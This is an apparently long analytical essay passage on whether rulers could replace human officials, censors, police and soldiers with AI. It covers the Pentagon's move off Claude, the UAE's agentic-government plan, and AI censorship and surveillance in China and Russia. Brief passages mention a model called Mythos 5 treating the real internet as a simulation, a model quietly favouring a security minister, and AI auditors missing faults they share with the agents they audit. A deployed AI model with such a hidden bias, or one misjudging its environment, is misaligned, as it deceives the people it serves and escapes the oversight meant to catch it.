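Replacing Claude took about seven months. Michael said on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and had finished moving the Palantir work months before. The Pentagon had planned to remove Claude entirely by the end of August but missed that date because several systems had Claude built into them, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported, citing the BBC. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael was a party to the dispute and Sankar's company sells the platform,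 so both had reasons to play down the difficulty.

Even so, the Pentagon dropped a vendor that would not accept its terms. It could do this because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models almost as good, and by February all three had agreed to lift their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. A company's refusal restrains a government only if competing companies also refuse. Michael said the Pentagon learned to keep several models in use at once. A smaller state might have no domestic supplier, and an export order from Washington could cut it off from all American suppliers at once.

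### Models anyone can download

A ruler could avoid vendors by downloading an open-weight model, which no company or foreign government could then switch off. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, that the best of these models was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, a gap that makes little difference for most office work.

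His dependence then moves to other people, as the table shows.

| How the ruler gets a model | Who can take it away | Whom he has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rents access to a foreign company's computers | The company or its government, at once | Both of them |
| Has a company install it on his own network | Nobody at once, but the company can withhold upgrades | The company, and the engineers who run his network |
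| Downloads open weights | Nobody, but the publisher can stop releasing new versions | His own engineers, and whoever trained the model |
| Trains his own | Nobody, as long as he has enough chips | Many more of his own engineers |

A ruler who downloads a model needs engineers more than one who rents it, because he must have people who can install it, retrain it and keep it secure. A company that rents out a model does much of this work itself. The ruler who downloads also depends on the publisher for the next version. If every publisher stopped releasing weights tomorrow, his copies would be about 15 months behind the leading models a year later, unless his engineers could improve them. That lag would matter little for processing licenses but a lot in a contest with foreign hackers.

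Officials also gain little from a good model if their systems restrict how they can use it. One American official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their email. Lifting such restrictions takes engineers as well, and each connection gives the people who maintain it another way to see or alter the work.

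### Systems that maintain themselves

The engineers might be needed only temporarily. Gunitsky says that AI systems will need human staff for the foreseeable future, but he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced this summer that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. By late 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of AI development tasks at Anthropic.

Much of the maintenance is software work that AI can increasingly do, such as fixing bugs, testing a new version or retraining a model after the law changes. Technicians would have to do the physical work. If 3% of the 70,000 chips that run a million AI officials failed each year, they would have to replace about six a day. These technicians would not be praetorians in Gunitsky's sense, because a ruler can tell whether a broken chip has been replaced and can find someone else to do it. They could still damage the machines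 or cut the power, so he would need guards on the building.

If AI took over the software work too, the ruler would stop depending on engineers, but he would also lose the people best able to tell him that something was wrong. An engineer retraining a model today might notice that it favours the security minister, whereas in a self-maintaining system only other copies could notice. The argument would then depend entirely on premise 5.

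A ruler could compromise by keeping a few engineers who can inspect the system but not change it. They could not sabotage it directly, but they could still lie about what they found. They would also need to understand the system about as well as its builders do, which takes time even with full access. For example, Anthropic had the records from the day Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation, but it still changed its explanation of the model's behaviour between July and September.

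## What governments have replaced so far, and which jobs still need people

By December 2026 several governments had announced that AI would do much of their officials' work, but none had publicly shown a ministry running without officials. Most of the systems they have deployed help officials work faster, and an official still signs the result.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. He promised "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also said the government would assess ministers on how well and how fast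 they adopted the agents.

Most of the work since then has been preparation. The newsletter Middle East AI News reported that the government unveiled four agents in May, and that in June 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints to build their own. By September, ministries had surveyed their services and decided which to convert first. The Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole project only on 25 November, seven months into the two-year period, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run agents. Mira, an assistant the public will use to reach government services, is due in March 2027.

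The four agents launched in May do narrow tasks. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one supports procurement teams, one helps check tax data, and one finds information for the staff who answer the public. The fourth helps technicians fix faults and also manages IT services, so it is the only one that clearly runs a service itself.

The target has become easier to meet. In April the prime minister spoke of agents that act and decide autonomously, but the November strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of the government's operations, services and procedures. Under that wording, a procedure could count even if an agent only finds a file and a clerk does everything else. In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said that agents would provide half of federal services within the next two years, according to the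 newspaper Emarat Al Youm. If he was counting from the day he spoke, the deadline has also moved, from April to October 2028.

Progress will also be hard to measure honestly. In each ministry, a team led by the minister carries out the change, sets its own targets and chooses the indicators for judging them, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A minister whose career depends on adoption therefore helps decide what counts as adoption. Stalin had the same principal-agent problem when his armed forces reported their own losses.

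The plan affects some 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, but the government has promised to train them and has announced no plan to dismiss them. The emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own programme, makes a similar promise. Al Naqbi (2026), in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*, argues that AI there will free employees for more complex work. If agents replaced half of the 80,000 federal employees, they would need about 2,700 chips, at the roughly 15 officials per chip implied by Epoch AI's median, and would cost about $270 million a year at Epoch's price. The UAE could easily afford that, so the cost of running copies does not explain why these officials keep their jobs.

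The UAE Ministry of Finance reported that its call centre, which uses generative AI, settled 97.11% of enquiries at first contact in the first half of 2026, above its target. This figure does not show how many calls the AI handled or whether the centre needed fewer staff. The state oil company, ADNOC, has gone further than the ministries. Its chief executive told the May retreat that it ran more than 115 AI agents in departments such as finance and auditing, and that trained employees had built another 3,000 for their own daily tasks. Unlike a ministry, ADNOC can use its profits to judge whether the agents help.

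Officials keep the final say on important matters. The government's principle is "human leads, AI enables", according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), and The Week (2026) reports that officials will set priorities and judge consequential questions. Al Olama described a federal "control tower" that records what agents do and how they decide, so that employees and other AI systems can audit them. The records will be useful after something goes wrong, but employees can read only a tiny fraction of them, and AI auditors may miss faults they share with the agents.

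Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* quotes an expert who wants each system to have a named owner, responsible for it as long as it runs. According to another comment in the article, many rules for governing AI are clear as strategy but are not yet part of daily work.

The UAE also depends on foreign suppliers. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 Emirati and international partners have joined FedAI. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services among the companies that will train federal staff. Abu Dhabi has a deal with OpenAI to cut processing times from days to minutes, and its Department of Government Enablement plans to make agents part of its workforce (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu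 Dhabi government processing times*). The federal strategy calls for at least 90% of its agents to run on secure government infrastructure. That would protect them from a sudden shutdown abroad, but a foreign company could still withhold the next version.

### Advisers and virtual ministers

In September the UAE also launched an AI adviser to the Cabinet (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). AI agents may do much of the staff work below that level. Daley, a professor, estimates in The National (2026) that a string of agents could write a minister's policy brief in perhaps 20 minutes, a task that takes staff a day.

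If he is right, a minister could get several competing briefs in a morning without a large staff. The briefs would share some mistakes if copies of one model wrote them all. But a department would find it harder to hide an awkward fact if the agents could read the original files.

Albania went further in 2025, when it appointed a virtual minister for public procurement. Kazakh official Konyashkin told journalists that Kazakhstan would not do the same for now, The Times of Central Asia reported. He explained that officials are responsible for their decisions, and suggested that governments might start to discuss giving algorithms some powers once AI answered correctly in 95 to 97% of cases.

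That is a low standard for a large government. If a million AI officials each made 50 decisions a day and got 97% of them right, they would make 1.5 million wrong decisions a day. Human officials may do no better, but a citizen can appeal to a clerk's superior, who can punish the clerk. Konyashkin's point about responsibility would apply even to a system that was right 99.9% of the time, because somebody has to answer for the remaining mistakes.

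### Russia's officials and presenters

Russia has made a bigger claim than the UAE but has fewer results. On 17 April 2025 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of the country's officials. RT's *AI can replace half of Russia's civil servants* quotes him as adding "possibly even more". He excluded doctors and teachers, for whom the human factor matters, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* (2025). He was giving an opinion about what the technology could do and did not announce any job cuts.

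A more careful official estimate is lower. In June 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova said that Russia's total need for staff could fall by 10% if the country realised 30% of the potential of AI and other new technologies, www1.ru (2026) reported. The labour ministry and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had examined about 900 groups of occupations. If the saving grows in proportion, realising the full potential would cut the need for staff by a third. The estimate doesn't contradict Shadaev's claim, because it covers the whole economy and his covered only officials.

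Golikova had said earlier that Russia had about 18 vacancies for every unemployed person, which also suggests a different motive from the one in the argument about copying. A government short of workers of any kind would want AI even if every official were perfectly loyal.

Russia's state broadcaster RT has replaced some people with artificial presenters, which please its head, Margarita Simonyan. Gunitsky points out that these presenters will not run onto a news set with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian television soon after the invasion of Ukraine. Ovsyannikova was an editor, however, so replacing the presenter would have removed the live set she ran onto but left her in her job.

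Few people present the news, so replacing them all with AI would eliminate few jobs. A ruler benefits because an AI presenter cannot refuse to read something or resign on air, but he still has to trust the editors who write and approve the script.

### China's digital employees and censors

Local governments in China have given some AI systems job titles. In February 2025 the government of Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI digital employees" that use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It assigned them 240 kinds of task, such as correcting the format of official documents and sending residents' complaints to the right department. Each has a human "guardian", an official responsible for its work.

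The 70 digital employees are better understood as 70 job descriptions, because each one can handle a thousand complaints at once if the district has enough chips. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many people the systems could replace. Futian's guardians do the job of the named owners that Computer Weekly's expert recommended. One guardian can formally be responsible for any number of copies, but can check only a few hundred decisions a day.

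Censorship is probably the political job that AI has taken over most fully. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) describes a system that involves both the state and private companies and now relies on powerful AI. Software can delete a post within seconds, and human censors could not read everything that a billion people write. The work also suits AI copies because a single mistake usually does little harm.

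AI may be least reliable at censorship in a crisis, when censors matter most. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the summary of a study that used an experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The study found that AI censors became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, because people who fear punishment stop writing what they think, which leaves fewer useful training examples. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people suddenly wrote honestly, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

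That study came before the strongest language models, which learn from text written all over the world and might recognise a new complaint without having seen one like it in China. Nobody has publicly shown that they solve the problem. In November 2022 the censors could not hide the protests against covid controls, although the government had strong reasons to suppress them.

### Watching the officials

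China's Zero Trust remains the clearest case of a government using AI to monitor its own staff. It flagged 8,700 officials before local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. Embezzlement and nepotism were common enough that many officials it had not yet caught also had an interest in stopping it, and they worked for the local governments that decided whether to keep using it.

A ruler who learned from this could run the system from the capital, where the officials it monitors cannot switch it off, and use it only to look for disloyalty, which would threaten fewer people than a search for corruption. He would catch fewer corrupt officials, but he may not mind, since an official who knows the ruler has a file on his thefts has a good reason to stay loyal.

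Zero Trust compared databases, which suits crimes that leave records, such as a county buying land from an official's cousin. Nagawa's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* is about a wider problem. Civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot see exactly what they want or do. States now collect more data on their officials, and AI tools can merge and analyse records that were once kept in separate systems, so a leader can find and punish many officials he considers disloyal. For example, a program could compare who opened a document with who was near a journalist's office the day before a story about it appeared.

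Nagawa draws on cases from both democracies and authoritarian states. The new legal protections she calls for could help in a country whose courts can enforce them. In an autocracy, officials' main protection is their collective power. It worked against Zero Trust, but it would be weaker if the ruler could replace them with AI copies.

### The last mile

Lian calls enforcement the "last mile" of repression, borrowing the delivery industry's term for the stretch from the depot to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive. AI can show an autocrat who opposes him, but enforcement still depends on people who may disobey. Lian expects autocrats' costs to rise in ways they do not foresee.

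One possible way is through police workload. Suppose a city's police can follow up 500 names a month, and human informers supply 400. The police can follow up every name, and the ruler can ask why if they do not. Software then supplies 10,000 names a month. The police can follow up only 5% of them, so they choose which suspects to pursue. A police chief who wants to protect a friend can now say he had no time. The ruler can hire more police, but he then has to find, train and vet them, so he faces the shortage he hoped to escape.

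If software ranked the names, the police chief would have less discretion, because the ruler could check whether the police had worked down the list. But the ranking would not make the police work harder, and most of the people on such a list are likely to be innocent. Officers who keep arresting people they believe to be harmless may become less willing to do it.

Martin Beraja and three fellow economists studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems in the 2010s. They found that governments bought more after unrest, and that places with more of the technology then had less unrest. To separate cause from effect, they used the weather. People protest more on fine days, but fine weather led to less protest in places that had already bought the systems than in places that had not. If the economists are right, surveillance technology does a good deal to limit unrest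 even when people still do the enforcing.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) stress the limits of surveillance in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, noting that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as surveillance has grown. This rise is compatible with cameras reducing protest, since they could reduce it in the towns that have them while wage theft and land seizures increase it everywhere. They accept that surveillance may prevent some dissent, and say it has made organising anonymously much harder.

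They also describe the people on whom the Chinese system relies, including neighbourhood committees, local cadres, community police stations and surveillance operatives. China built this network over decades before adding the software, so its cameras help a large existing staff. Carrozza and her co-authors worry most about countries without such a network, which can now buy key components of China's system ready-made. Lian's argument suggests that those countries would gain less from it than China does, because they would learn who their opponents were without having the committees and police to act on it. But even a weak police force can arrest a few organisers if it knows who they are.

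More governments are buying these tools. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Feldstein and Joshi consider the spread of AI a big factor, because it lets security forces go through messages, bank records and location data much faster than people can. The index is weak evidence of AI's role, since it also reflects internet shutdowns, which don't need AI.

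Feldstein and Joshi also note that protesters forced the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh from office. In Bangladesh, the outcome depended on whether the army would use force. In August 2024, crowds in the capital defied a curfew, the army decided not to fire on them, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. Better surveillance would not have kept her in power, because everybody could already see where the protesters were.

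### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons are the most direct challenge to Lian's argument, since a weapon cannot refuse to fire out of sympathy. Some already work with little human control. Harpy, an Israeli drone from around 1990, circles an area and dives into enemy radars without further orders from its crew. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were flying drones that steered themselves over the last stretch to a target, because jamming often cut the pilot's radio link, though the pilot usually still chose the target.

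Armed drones reduce the number of people who must be willing to kill. In Dhaka, thousands of soldiers would have had to obey an order to fire. A few drone crews could attack a crowd from a distance, and a ruler would need to vet only those crews, their commanders and the engineers who maintain the software.

But killing is a small part of enforcement. Drones cannot search a house, guard a prison or question a suspect, and a ruler who attacks his own capital with them destroys the economy that pays for his government. AI would need robot bodies to do police work, and those are expensive and slow to build. Governments may also agree to limit autonomous weapons. Even Al Olama, who wants agents throughout his government, has called for clear international rules to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch missiles.

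### Seven jobs compared

The main obstacle to replacing judges is legal, since software could already draft many rulings. In 2022 China's highest court said that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place. The Communist Party has reason to like this rule, because anyone who could alter a model that decided every case could alter every verdict in the country.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far AI had copied seven jobs by late 2026.

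| Job | How far AI has copied it | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Partly. Agents answer enquiries, check tax data and sort documents. | The best agent finished only 62.5% of the office tasks in ShellBench, and officials answer for the results. |
| Censor | Mostly, for routine posts. | Accuracy may fall in a crisis, and people still decide what to ban. |
| Analyst | Mostly, for reading and summarising. Partly, for judging what the material means. | Software cannot find facts that nobody recorded, and copies share their mistakes. |
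| Software specialist | Mostly, where a computer can check the result, as in breaking into a network. | A few engineers still direct and maintain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. |
| Judge | Hardly. Software searches the law and drafts text. | The law requires a person to decide, and someone has to answer for the verdict. |
| Police officer | Partly, for watching and identifying people. Not for arrests. | Arrests need people, who can refuse, or robots that do not yet exist in useful numbers. |
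| Soldier | Partly, for finding and striking targets from the air. | People still choose most targets, and holding a city takes troops on the ground. |
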